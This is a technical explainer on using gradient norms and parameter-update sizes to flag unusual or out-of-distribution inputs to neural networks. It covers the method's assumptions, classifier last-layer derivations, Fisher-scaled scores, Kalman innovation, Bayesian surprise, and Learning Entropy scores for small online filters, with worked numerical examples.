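# Large gradients and parameter updates as a sign of unusual inputs to neural networks

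## The idea and what it assumes

A neural network uses adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output. Training changes the parameters until the outputs are close to the right answers. Several research groups have proposed measuring how much a single input would change the parameters, because an unusually large change may mean that the input is unlike anything in the training data.

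The idea is meant for monitoring models in use. Machine learning commonly assumes that inputs in use come from the same source as the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls this the closed-set assumption. It is often wrong. A classifier, a network that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, has to pick one of them even when the input belongs to none. A road-sign classifier will therefore label a photograph of a sandwich as a road sign, possibly with high confidence. Detecting such inputs would let an operator know which answers to distrust.

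### Loss, gradient and learning step

The *loss* is a number that measures how far an output lies from a *target*, the answer that the output ought to match. The *gradient* is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives how the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. A learning step moves every parameter a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}}; x, y)$$

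Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $x$ for the input, $y$ for the target, $\nabla L$ for the gradient of the loss, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, a small number that sets the step length. The difference between the new and old parameters is the *parameter update*. Under this simple rule, the update is the gradient times a constant, so measuring either gives the same information. Most networks learn by more elaborate rules, called optimisers, which rescale the gradient and often mix in earlier gradients, so the update can differ a good deal from the current gradient. Researchers express the gradient's size as a single number, the *gradient norm*, which is either the sum of the absolute values of its entries (L1) or the square root of the sum of their squares (L2).

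For example, suppose a model with one parameter, $w = 2$, predicts $w \times x$, and its loss is half the squared error. For the input 3 and the target 6.3, the prediction is 6 and the gradient is $(6 - 6.3) \times 3 = -0.9$. With a learning rate of 0.01, $w$ moves from 2 to 2.009. If the target were 12, the gradient would be $-18$ and the update would be twenty times as large.

Ordinary training processes a stored dataset in batches, averages the gradients within each batch, and ends before the model is released. *Online learning* continues input by input while the model is in use. The model makes a prediction, receives the target, and updates its parameters slightly before processing the next input.

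### Models that update and models that stay frozen

An online learner updates its parameters anyway, so a monitor only has to record the size of the update. A frozen model's parameters no longer change, but an engineer can still compute the gradient for an input and a chosen target, record its norm and discard the gradient. This probe measures how large a correction the model would need.

Most deployed models are frozen between releases. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the life of a language model as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Developers collect feedback and train new versions in a separate phase, but the version in use does not learn from its users. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described deployed language models as "largely static". When a chat assistant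 seems to learn, it is usually using a separate database of notes, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out, and looking up a note does not change the model's parameters. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) says that even research on continual learning, the study of models that keep acquiring knowledge, largely treats the problem as managing the text that a model receives.

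One reason to freeze a network's parameters is that benchmark reports, safety reviews, integration tests and outside sign-offs all refer to one exact set of them. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes losing that certification as the main drawback of learning in deployment, ahead of computing time.

There are a growing number of exceptions. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that change parameters during use, some of them within a single long text. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the coding tool Cursor ships a new version of its Composer model as often as every five hours. *ContinualDrive* (2026) updates driving planners after deployment, using one group of driving logs at a time. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) updates a small language model every night from its own work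 that day. The last three are fast release cycles rather than online learning in the strict sense, which matters for monitoring (assumption 4 below). A later section covers the deep networks that do update in use.

### The idea and its five assumptions

A well-trained model gives nearly right outputs on familiar inputs, so its parameters need only small corrections for them, and an input that requires a large correction is probably unfamiliar. In *Backpropagated Gradient Representations for Anomaly Detection*, Kwon, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2020) write, "Anomalies require more drastic model updates". They give the example of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it. After training on images of the digit 0, the autoencoder can draw curves. Given a 5, it reproduces the curved top and bottom but not the straight strokes in the middle, and it would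 need larger updates to get those right.

The assumption that familiar inputs produce small updates is better supported than the assumption that unfamiliar inputs produce large ones. Training lowers the loss on the training data, which more or less ensures the first. It doesn't guarantee the second, because it included no unfamiliar inputs. Schulze et al. (2022) start from the more cautious premise that unusual samples cause a *different* distribution of gradients, which need not be larger. Their detector feeds the raw gradients from several training steps into a second neural network, which is less simple than monitoring a single number.

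Watching a single number works only if a chain of five assumptions holds.

1. **A target is available at the time of use.** In forecasting it arrives by itself, since tomorrow's electricity demand is known tomorrow. A language model can use the next word of the text in front of it. A classifier at work has no labels, so researchers supply artificial ones. Kwon and colleagues use the input itself as the autoencoder's target, while Lee, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis*, combine several classes into one "confounding label". User feedback is a tempting substitute and a risky one. In one of Kongsilp's experiments the simulated customers could not see whether the model had completed their task, and 80% of the attempts it went on to learn from were failures for which the customer had thanked it. An update computed from that kind of target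 measures the customer's manners as much as anything.

2. **The loss is higher on unusual inputs.** Salehi and colleagues give counterexamples in both directions. An autoencoder that reproduces ordinary images perfectly can still show a high loss when an image shifts by one pixel, and autoregressive models, which predict data piece by piece, sometimes assign a higher likelihood (so a lower loss) to abnormal samples than to normal ones. An artificial target can even turn the assumption upside down. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, compare a classifier's output with a uniform target that gives every class the same probability. A confident output lies far from uniform, and familiar inputs tend to produce the confident outputs. Gradients therefore come out larger for *familiar* data, and their detector treats small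 gradients as the suspicious ones. So "large gradient, unusual input" is not even a definite claim until someone names the target.

3. **A higher loss gives a larger gradient.** In the one-parameter model above, the gradient is the error times the input, so the error alone does not settle its size; the next section explains how far loss and gradient can part ways. There is an awkwardness here for supporters of the method. If this assumption held exactly, the gradient norm would rank inputs just as the loss does, and nobody would need to compute it. Kwon, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Detection Through Model-Based Characterization of Neural Networks*, trained an autoencoder on images of the digit 5 and found that the L2 norm of the gradient separated 5s from other digits better than the reconstruction error did, although they had computed the gradient from that very error.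 The method needs the assumption to hold roughly and to fail in a useful way.

4. **The update due to one input can be seen separately.** Batches hide it. Suppose a batch holds 64 examples whose gradients all point the same way, and one of them is twenty times the usual size. The average is then only 1.3 times the usual size, and in a batch of a thousand about 1.02 times. Each of Cursor's five-hour cycles draws on billions of tokens (word fragments) from user interactions, and Jackson and colleagues report that their training signal is so noisy that it needs large batches to show progress. Kongsilp's nightly training mixes the day's lessons with replayed older ones. From the total change in such a system, nobody could pick out one strange request. An engineer can compute per-example gradients on the side, but that amounts to probing a frozen copy.

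5. **The usual size of updates is stable enough to serve as a baseline.** "Large" means large compared with something, and in a learning model the something moves. Left to judge their own work, Kongsilp's models improved and then decayed. If errors fall and rise again like that, a threshold from a good month will mean something else in a bad one. Freezing removes this source of drift, although the mix of incoming requests can still change. Salehi and colleagues count the choice of threshold among the basic difficulties of anomaly detection even without a moving model.

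Freezing a model therefore makes assumption 4 easy to meet and assumption 5 easier, but it makes assumption 1 hard to meet because the true target is usually missing. An online forecaster gets its target without extra work, but its baseline is unsteady. Assumptions 2 and 3 are a problem for both.

### Unusual compared with what

An *in-distribution* input comes from the same source as the training data, and an *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input does not. Researchers have several related names for the task of telling them apart. Novelty detection treats everything outside a single known class as new. In anomaly detection, the training data may include some abnormal samples. Open-set recognition involves classifying inputs from the known classes as well as flagging those from unknown ones. Salehi and colleagues note that researchers use the terms interchangeably.

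Whether an input is unusual depends on the model. Lee and colleagues imagine showing a handwritten 1 to two networks, one trained on the digits 0 and 6 and the other on 0, 6 and 7. Neither has a class for 1, so both will answer wrongly, but the second has learned straight lines from the 7s and can represent the image fairly well. They argue that the first network therefore needs a larger change to its parameters. If so, gradient size reflects features the network has not learned, and a new class made of familiar features may go undetected.

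Researchers test a detector by giving it ordinary and unusual inputs and checking whether the unusual ones score higher. The *AUROC* is the chance that a random unusual input scores higher than a random ordinary one. Suppose the score is the gradient norm, and nineteen of twenty ordinary inputs have norms between 1 and 2 while the other has a norm of 6. Five unusual inputs have norms of 0.5, 3, 4, 5 and 8. Those at 3, 4 and 5 each score higher than nineteen ordinary inputs, the one at 8 scores higher than all twenty, and the one at 0.5 scores higher than none. That makes 77 of the 100 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 77%. Guessing gives 50%, and a figure well below 50% means the detector tends to score ordinary inputs higher than unusual ones.

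*FPR95* is instead measured at a single threshold, set so that the detector accepts 95% of ordinary inputs. It is the share of unusual inputs that the detector also accepts at that threshold. In the example, a threshold of 2 accepts nineteen of the twenty ordinary inputs and one of the five unusual ones, so the FPR95 is 20%. Lower is better, and random guessing gives 95%. Neither figure depends on how rare unusual inputs are in practice.

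A good score on one kind of unusual input is weak evidence of a good score on another. A *new class* is a kind of thing absent from training, like the sandwich among the road signs. A *changed setting* puts familiar things in different circumstances, such as road signs in rain. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) gives an example with machines at Bosch, where models had to cope with 25 product configurations introduced over five years. A *corrupted input* is damaged before it reaches the model, for example by a blurred lens or by an attacker who alters pixels to force a wrong answer.

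In novelty-detection experiments by Kwon and colleagues, gradients detected some unusual inputs much better than others. They trained small classifiers on an autoencoder's gradients, using noisy copies of ordinary images as the unusual examples. For new classes, the average AUROC was 95.3% on handwritten digits and 91.8% on pictures of clothing, but only 58.2% on small colour photographs, not far above guessing. For traffic signs under rain, haze, blur or a dirty lens it was 74.6%, and mild versions of these conditions were hard to detect. To detect new classes, they took gradients from the decoder's first layer, where they expected information about the object as a whole. To detect changed conditions, they used its last layer, which deals with edges and colours. An operator who does not know which kind of unusual input to expect cannot choose the layer in advance. Lee and colleagues also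 report uneven gains over earlier detectors, with best-case AUROC gains of 2.7% for OOD images, 19.8% for attacked images and 35.6% for corrupted ones.

The last kind is a *change in the rule* that links inputs to outputs. Suppose a model forecasts electricity demand from the temperature and the hour, and many households then install heat pumps. The inputs on a cold evening are the same as before, but demand is higher. A frozen model probed with an artificial target will return the same gradient as before, because nothing that enters the calculation has changed. Only the true target can reveal the difference. The one-parameter model was a simple example of this, since the input was 3 both times and the large update came entirely from the target. An online forecaster would therefore produce large updates after the heat pumps arrived, but an engineer who searched the inputs for the cause would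 find nothing unusual.

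## What makes a gradient large

A linear predictor multiplies each input number $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds the results to get its prediction $\hat{y}$. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient entry for each weight is the error times the matching input, as in the one-parameter model above:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = (\hat{y} - y)\,x_i, \qquad \|\nabla L\|_2 = |\hat{y} - y| \cdot \|x\|_2$$

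This formula has no term for how rare the input is. If the errors are equal, a common input made of large numbers gives a larger gradient than a rare input made of small ones. An input of all zeros gives a gradient of zero, however wrong the prediction. The gradient also depends on the units. If an engineer switches a demand forecasting model's wind speed input from metres per second to kilometres per hour and divides its weight by 3.6, every prediction stays the same, but the gradient entry for wind speed becomes 3.6 times as large.

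An input's rarity affects its gradient only through training, which shrinks the errors on familiar inputs. At a minimum of the loss, the gradients of the training examples cancel on average, but they need not vanish one by one. If the same input occurs twice in training, with targets 5 and 7, the best prediction is 6 and both examples keep an error of 1 however long training lasts. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, expect gradients for the training data to end up close to zero because a fully trained network sits at a minimum of the loss, but a minimum does not guarantee this. *CUPID* (2026), a method for estimating a model's uncertainty, relies on a theorem that gradients of the model's *output* vanish near the training data. That can hold for a classifier whose probabilities have settled near 0 and 1, but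 not for a linear predictor, because the gradient of its output is $x$ both before and after training.

### The last layer of a classifier

The earlier layers of a classifier compute a list of numbers $h$, the *features*, from the input. The last layer combines them into one score $z_k$ for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, $L = -\sum_k t_k \log p_k$, where the target $t$ is a list of probabilities. For an ordinary label, $t_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others.

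1. Since $\log p_k = z_k - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$ and the entries of $t$ add up to 1, the loss equals $\log \sum_j e^{z_j} - \sum_k t_k z_k$.
2. Its derivative with respect to a score is $\partial L / \partial z_k = p_k - t_k$.
3. The weight $W_{ik}$ multiplies feature $h_i$ on its way into score $z_k$, so $\partial L / \partial W_{ik} = h_i\,(p_k - t_k)$.
4. Adding up the absolute values over all features and classes gives a product of two sums:

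$$\|\nabla_W L\|_1 = \|h\|_1 \cdot \|p - t\|_1$$

This is error times input again, with the features as the input. Huang and colleagues derived the product for a uniform target, and *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (Igoe, Chung and colleagues, 2022) restated it in terms of $h$ and $p$. The output factor $\|p - t\|_1$ lies between 0 and 2, while the feature factor has no upper limit. If the target is a single class $k$, the output factor is $2(1 - p_k)$, twice the total probability the model gave to the other classes.

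Suppose a three-class classifier gives class 1 a high probability for a familiar input and spreads probability more evenly across the classes for an unfamiliar one. The table gives the L1 norm of the last layer's gradient for three choices of target.

| Target | Familiar input: $p = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01)$, $\lVert h\rVert_1 = 10$ | Unfamiliar input: $p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$, $\lVert h\rVert_1 = 6$ |
|---|---|---|
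| The model's own prediction, class 1 | 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 | 6 × 1.00 = 6.0 |
| Uniform, one third for each class | 10 × 1.29 = 12.9 | 6 × 0.33 = 2.0 |
| Class 2 (a wrong label for the familiar input) | 10 × 1.98 = 19.8 | 6 × 1.40 = 8.4 |

Whether unusual inputs have larger or smaller gradients than familiar ones depends on the target. The unfamiliar input's gradient norm is fifteen times the familiar input's when the target is the model's own prediction, but less than a sixth of it when the target is uniform. Huang and colleagues, whose GradNorm detector uses the uniform target, saw the same reversal when they changed the target on a real image classifier.

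Igoe and colleagues point out that an earlier detector by Lee and AlRegib also used a uniform target, but Lee and AlRegib expected new inputs to produce larger gradients. They reasoned that a deep network's features already work well for familiar data, so only a new input should require a large change. At the last layer, this is wrong whenever familiar inputs have more confident outputs and larger features.

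The familiar column has larger features to match what Huang and colleagues measured in their classifier. This difference may also explain why the model's own prediction makes a weak target. With that target, an unfamiliar input has a larger output factor but a smaller feature factor. The two partly cancel, so an unfamiliar input with small enough features would look ordinary. With a uniform target, both factors are larger for familiar inputs. Huang and colleagues found that the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped heavily when the target was the model's own prediction, and much less when it was uniform. Igoe and colleagues propose a compromise that averages the norm over all labels, weighted by the model's probabilities. In the example, this gives 0.8 for the familiar input and 7.4 for the unfamiliar one.

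The largest value in the table, 19.8, comes from a familiar input with a wrong label. The unfamiliar input gives at most 9.6, even when labeled with its least likely class. The problem gets worse as the model becomes more confident on ordinary inputs, because $1 - p_k$ then comes closer to 1 when one of them is mislabeled. A monitor that looks for the largest updates in a classifier learning from human labels may therefore find labeling errors before it finds unfamiliar inputs.

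Earlier layers follow the same pattern. In any fully connected layer, the gradient for one input is the product of the numbers entering the layer and the error passed back from later layers, which starts as $p - t$. Dauncey and colleagues measured gradients in two image generators, one with 1,353 layers and one with 276, and found that the norms differed by orders of magnitude between layers. A single norm for the whole network therefore mostly reflects the few layers with the largest gradients.

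### Dividing by the usual size

One remedy for both problems, the units and the dominant layers, is to compare each entry of the gradient with its usual size. The *Fisher information matrix* $F$ supplies the usual sizes. To compute it, one draws outcomes from the model's own predicted probabilities, takes the gradient $g$ of the log-probability of each outcome, and averages the products of its entries:

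$$F = \mathbb{E}\left[g\,g^{\top}\right], \qquad \text{score} = g^{\top} F^{-1} g$$

For cross-entropy, $g$ is the negative of the loss gradient. For squared error, it is the negative gradient of the loss divided by the variance of the noise in the targets. The diagonal entries of $F$ are the average squared gradients for individual parameters, and the off-diagonal entries describe how pairs of these gradients vary together. If the off-diagonal entries are zero, the score is the sum of $g_i^2 / F_{ii}$.

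Suppose a linear predictor has a noise variance of 1 and two unrelated inputs, one usually about 10 in size and the other about 0.1. The diagonal of $F$ is then 100 and 0.01. If the prediction error is 1, an ordinary input of (10, 0.1) gives a gradient with a raw L2 norm of 10.0 and a score of 1 + 1 = 2. With the same error, making the second number ten times its usual size changes the input to (10, 1). The raw norm barely rises, to 10.05, but the score rises to 1 + 100 = 101.

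For a linear predictor, the score is the squared error divided by the noise variance, times a measure of how far the inputs lie from their usual range. Dauncey and colleagues similarly compare gradients to *leverage* in regression, the influence that a single data point has on the fitted prediction at that point. The score also doesn't depend on units, because changing them alters $g$ and $F$ together.

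The statistician C. R. Rao published this score as a significance test in 1948. For data that the model describes correctly, its average equals the number of parameters (2 in the example, the same as the ordinary input's score). *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues, 2022) considers it alongside other classical tests, including the Wald test, which refits the model to the new data and measures how far the parameters move. The Wald test is the closest of these to measuring an update, but it proved impractical because approximating the refit with a few optimisation steps gave very unstable updates. Rao's score needs only the gradient at the current parameters.

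$F$ is hard to use because it has a row and a column for every parameter. Dauncey and colleagues estimate that storing it for an image generator with about 44 million parameters would take some 7,700 terabytes. $F$ may also have no inverse. Researchers therefore approximate it, and the crudest approximation replaces $F$ with the identity matrix, which gives the raw squared norm again.

Better approximations do not reliably give better detectors. Bergamin and colleagues kept only the diagonal of $F$, estimated it from training data, and tested five versions of generative models, which learn to assign probabilities to whole images. With pictures of clothing as ordinary data and handwritten digits as unusual data, the scaled score had a higher AUROC than the raw norm for four of the five. With small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) as ordinary data and house numbers (SVHN) as unusual data, the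 raw norm did better for all five, by 2 to 16 percentage points. But the raw norm failed badly when they trained on the house numbers instead. They suspect that keeping only the diagonal works less well in models with more parameters.

Dauncey and colleagues compromised by giving each layer its own scale. Their method records the usual gradient norm of every layer on ordinary images, then flags inputs whose layer norms are jointly improbable, whether too large or too small. On single images from five datasets, using one type of generator, it beat a test of whether an image's likelihood is abnormally high or low in 17 of 20 dataset pairings. But it was far from dependable. With a model trained on a varied set of photographs, its AUROC for detecting pictures of celebrities' faces was only 30%, meaning it usually ranked the faces as more ordinary than the photographs.

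The usual gradient sizes used for scaling also depend on the data they are estimated from. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, note that outsiders rarely have a language model's training data, so they have to estimate any scaling from substitute text. The paper uses the gradient of a predicted probability rather than of the loss, but the scaling problem is the same. They trained a small language model to sort newsgroup posts into 20 groups, then estimated the scaling from one broad topic at a time. The unscaled norm ranked test posts more similarly to the full-data scaling (a rank correlation of 0.979) than any of the one-topic scalings did (0.920 to 0.962). Each one-topic scaling lowered the scores of posts on its own topic.

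Grünefeld and colleagues treat this as a bias, which it is for their purpose. But in monitoring, scaling gradients by last month's requests gives a score for how much a new request differs from them, which may be exactly what an operator wants to know. Their other argument is harder to answer. In large networks, $F$ is close to zero in most directions, so engineers add a constant to it before inverting it. The constant is much larger than $F$ in those directions, so the scaled score moves back towards the raw norm.

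### Uncertain and settled learners

The Fisher-scaled score treats the model's parameters as known. An online learner is usually still unsure of them, and some of its errors come from that. The *Kalman filter*, an algorithm that navigation systems use to estimate a quantity from noisy measurements, takes this into account. Along with its current estimate it stores a variance $P$, which describes how uncertain the estimate is. When a measurement with noise variance $R$ arrives, the difference $e$ between the measurement and the prediction has an expected variance of $P + R$, because either the estimate or the measurement may be off. Engineers call $e$ the *innovation*, and the innovation test compares its square with that variance:

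$$\frac{e^2}{P + R}$$

The ratio averages 1 when the filter's assumptions are correct, so a value of 9 means an error three times the expected size. The filter then moves its estimate by $e \cdot P / (P + R)$, a share of the error that grows with $P$.

The innovation test measures how improbable an observation was, not how much it changed the learner. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) collects 18 mathematical definitions of surprise and separates, among other kinds, those that measure a mismatch between prediction and observation from those that measure a change of belief. For example, someone who opens the curtains on fresh snow after a forecast of sunshine might be surprised because the prediction failed, or because they now have to trust the forecast less.

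*Bayesian surprise* measures the change of belief. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, start with an observer who assigns a probability $P(M)$ to every model $M$ of the world under consideration. An observation $D$ changes these to $P(M \mid D)$ by Bayes' theorem. The surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, from the old beliefs to the new:

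$$S(D) = \sum_M P(M \mid D)\,\log_2 \frac{P(M \mid D)}{P(M)}$$

For a continuous range of models, an integral replaces the sum. Itti and Baldi call the unit a "wow". If an observer gives two models equal odds, an observation with a probability of one in a million under both models leaves the odds unchanged, so it carries no surprise. An observation with a probability of 90% under one model and 10% under the other had a 50% probability beforehand, but it shifts the odds to nine to one and carries 0.53 wows.

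Rare events can thus be unsurprising in this sense. *Novelty or Surprise?* discusses a similar case and expresses doubt that belief change is the only or best Bayesian account of surprise. Itti and Baldi do have some evidence that the distinction matters in practice. They tracked the eyes of eight people watching video clips, and their surprise measure predicted where people looked nearly 20% better than the next best measure, which detected outliers. Their experiment tested human attention, so it doesn't show which inputs a network has failed to learn.

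*A Computational Theory of Surprise* (Baldi, 2002) gives an example that helps separate surprise from raw gradients. Static on a television screen is surprising for a few seconds. After that the viewer expects random dots, and further frames change no beliefs, although each frame is extremely improbable. A network trained to predict the next frame would keep making errors, so its gradients would stay large even with nothing left to learn.

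An example with one parameter is enough to compare all these measures. Two learners estimate the same constant from readings with a noise variance of 1. The uncertain learner has had about one reading, so the variance of its estimate, $P$, is 1. The settled learner has had about a hundred, so its $P$ is 0.01. Each learner then receives a reading that differs from its prediction by 3.

| Measure | Uncertain learner, $P = 1$ | Settled learner, $P = 0.01$ |
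|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient (absolute value) | 3 | 3 |
| Fisher-scaled score, $e^2 / R$ | 9 | 9 |
| Innovation test, $e^2 / (P + R)$ | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| Change in the estimate | 1.5 | 0.03 |
| Bayesian surprise, in wows | 1.76 | 0.06 |

The same error moves the uncertain learner fifty times as far as the settled one, but it is less unusual for the uncertain learner. Under Gaussian assumptions, an error at least this large should occur about once in 30 readings for the uncertain learner and about once in 350 for the settled one. The innovation test and the size of the update therefore rank the two cases in opposite orders. To produce as much Bayesian surprise in the settled learner, a reading would have to miss its prediction by nearly 16 standard deviations of the noise.

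This makes a fixed threshold on update size unreliable in a learner of this kind, since almost everything exceeds it early on and almost nothing does later. Baldi shows that the surprise per observation falls roughly in proportion to $1/N$ after $N$ observations, even though the world stays equally noisy. The formula shows why. Once $P$ is small, the surprise is close to the innovation ratio multiplied by $P / 2R$ (in natural-log units), so it depends on both how improbable the observation was and how much the learner still has to learn. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that with enough ordinary data, uncertainty about the parameters nearly disappears, even though unusual inputs can still occur.

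Update size is a better sign of unusual inputs when there is more than one parameter, because a learner can be fairly certain about some parameters and uncertain about others. Suppose a filter has two weights. It has learned the first one well, with a variance of 0.01. The second belongs to an input that has always been zero, so its variance is still 1. An ordinary input of (1, 0) with an error of 3 changes the weights by 0.03. If the second input is then nonzero for the first time, giving (1, 1), the same error changes the second weight by 1.5. The large update therefore points to an unfamiliar input. The innovation ratio, by contrast, *falls* from 8.9 to 4.5, because the unfamiliar input raises the filter's expected variance from 1.01 to 2.01. That increase is itself a useful warning, and it can be computed before the target is known.

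Plain gradient descent stores no variances, and its gradient norm in this example rises only from 3 to 4.2. *Online Natural Gradient as a Kalman Filter* (Ollivier, 2017) shows that online gradient descent becomes exactly equivalent to a Kalman filter for a model with fixed unknown parameters if it multiplies each gradient by $F^{-1}$ and uses a learning rate of $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$. A larger or constant learning rate corresponds to a filter that gradually forgets old data. Such a filter never settles completely, so its updates stay responsive, but they also react more to noise. Ollivier adds that neither method scales well to models of the size now in common use, so engineers still have to approximate $F$.

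## Detecting novelty from weight updates in small online learners

The most literal tests of the idea come from signal processing. An *adaptive filter* is a small predictor that forecasts the next value of a series, such as a heartbeat signal, from the last few values. It learns online, using each new value as the target for the forecast it just made. Assumption 1 therefore holds automatically, and assumption 4 holds because each update comes from a single observation.

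These filters are barely neural networks. Several of the experiments below use a *quadratic neural unit*. Given four past values, it adds a constant 1, forms all 15 products of two of these five numbers (squares included), multiplies each product by a weight and sums the results. The forecast is linear in the weights, so the error-times-input formula still applies, with the 15 products as the inputs. The usual learning rule, normalised least mean squares, also divides by the squared size of the input:

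$$\Delta w_i = \frac{\eta\, e\, x_i}{\epsilon + \|x\|_2^2}$$

Here $e$ is the target minus the forecast, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Because of the division, the size of the update does not reliably indicate the size of the gradient. If every $x_i$ doubles and the error stays the same, the gradient norm doubles, but the update norm falls by about half.

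### Learning Entropy

Bukovsky (2013), in *Learning Entropy*, proposed scoring each new observation by how many weights it changes by an unusually large amount. Bukovsky, Kinsner and Homma (2019), in *Learning Entropy as a Learning-Based Information Concept*, revised the calculation. Despite its name, learning entropy doesn't involve probabilities.

1. Train the filter repeatedly on an initial stretch of data until the updates stop shrinking. They need not reach zero. A filter too simple for its data keeps making errors, and its updates level off at a steady size.
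2. Run the filter forward through new data, updating it once per value. For each weight, keep the sizes of the last $M$ updates and compute their mean and standard deviation.
3. Count the weights whose newest update exceeds its mean by more than $\alpha$ standard deviations. (The 2013 version instead asked whether the update exceeded $\alpha$ times the mean.)
4. Repeat the count for several values of $\alpha$, since nobody knows the best one in advance, and average the results:

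$$E_A = \frac{1}{n\, n_\alpha} \sum_{\alpha} N(\alpha)$$

$N(\alpha)$ is the count for one value of $\alpha$, $n$ is the number of weights, and $n_\alpha$ is the number of values tried. The score is 0 if no update is unusual at any setting and 1 if every update is unusual at every setting.

Bukovsky demonstrated this on a chaotic series produced by the Mackey–Glass equation. The values in such a series never repeat exactly, but each follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The series had 701 points, and Bukovsky changed the value at point 500 by 1%. A quadratic unit with 15 weights trained on the first 200 points 300 times, then ran through the rest. The window covered 60 updates, about one cycle of the series.

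At the strictest setting, $\alpha = 6.08$, three points each had one unusual weight, and only one of the three, point 503, had anything to do with the disturbance. The counts in *Learning Entropy* separate them as $\alpha$ falls:

| $\alpha$ | 6.08 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point 311 (ordinary) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Point 503 (just after the disturbance) | 1 | 3 | 7 | 12 | 14 | 14 | 15 |
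| Point 678 (ordinary) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Point 503 scores 66 out of a possible 105, or 0.63, and the other two score about 0.10. The response came three points late, probably because the altered value had by then become one of the filter's inputs.

Using many values of $\alpha$ still leaves some choice to the operator. Bukovsky recommends values close to the largest one that flags anything, and the operator can find that value only after seeing the whole record.

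Bukovsky also applies the same count to the differences between successive updates, to the differences between those differences, and so on. He calls the results higher orders of Learning Entropy. They gave clearer peaks in the chaotic series, but on a heartbeat recording they peaked one sample later than the first order.

### A worked z-score

The 2019 paper adds a more direct version. It turns each update into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds its recent mean, and adds up the scores:

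$$z_i = \frac{|\Delta w_i| - \text{mean}_i}{\text{SD}_i}, \qquad E = \sum_i z_i$$

Suppose a filter has three weights and learns by the plain gradient rule with a learning rate of 0.1. Its error is usually about 0.2, but for the newest observation it is 0.15. The first two inputs have their usual values, and the third is eight times its usual size.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
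| Usual input | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| New input | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Mean of recent update sizes | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| Standard deviation | 0.005 | 0.0025 | 0.001 |
| New update size (0.1 × 0.15 × input) | 0.015 | 0.0075 | 0.012 |
| z-score | −1 | −1 | 10 |

The sum is 8, a clear signal, although the error is smaller than usual. The L1 norm of the whole update rises only from 0.032 to 0.0345, so it would have missed this signal. Like Fisher scaling, comparing each weight with its own past keeps large updates from hiding small ones and makes the units irrelevant.

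Bukovsky and colleagues point out a weakness in adding z-scores. If ten other weights, rather than two, had scored −1, the total would have been zero. They therefore also give a version that ignores weights with z-scores below a chosen level $\beta$ and adds up only the excess above it. With $\beta = 1$, the example scores 9 no matter how many ordinary weights the filter has.

### Two related scores

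*Error and learning based novelty detection* (ELBND) multiplies each update by the current error and takes either the largest product or the sum:

$$\text{ELBND} = \max_i |\Delta w_i \, e| \quad \text{or} \quad \sum_i |\Delta w_i \, e|$$

ELBND needs no window, so it works from the first observation. But the weight update already has the error as a factor, so multiplying the update by the error squares the error, and the score mostly follows the error's size. In the example, the largest product is 0.00225, compared with a usual 0.004, so ELBND rates the observation as less novel than average.

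Cejnek and Bukovsky (2018), in *Concept drift robust adaptive novelty detection for data streams*, tested ELBND and Learning Entropy on two artificial streams whose behaviour drifted slowly. The scores had to detect changes in the underlying system in one stream and outliers in the other, while ignoring the drift. Both beat plain prediction error and sample entropy, a statistical measure of irregularity.

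*Extreme Seeking Entropy* (ESE) replaces the z-score with an estimate of how improbable each update is. Vrba and Mareš (2020), in *Introduction to Extreme Seeking Entropy*, note that a mean and a standard deviation describe a lopsided distribution badly, and that only the large updates matter. They rely on a theorem from extreme value statistics: for a wide range of distributions, the values above a high threshold approximately follow a *generalized Pareto distribution*. For each weight, they take the largest past updates (in one version, the top 10%) and fit

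$$F(x) = 1 - \left(1 + \xi\,\frac{x - u}{s}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where $u$ is the location (roughly the threshold), $s$ is the scale and $\xi$ controls how slowly the tail thins out. The score combines all the weights:

$$\text{ESE} = -\log \prod_{i} \bigl(1 - F_i(|\Delta w_i|)\bigr)$$

A weight whose update is below its threshold adds nothing to the score. Suppose only 1% of the updates in one weight's tail are larger than its current update, which makes the current update about a one-in-1,000 event among all updates to that weight. If the other weights stay below their thresholds, the score is $-\log 0.01 = 4.6$. Two such weights would give 9.2.

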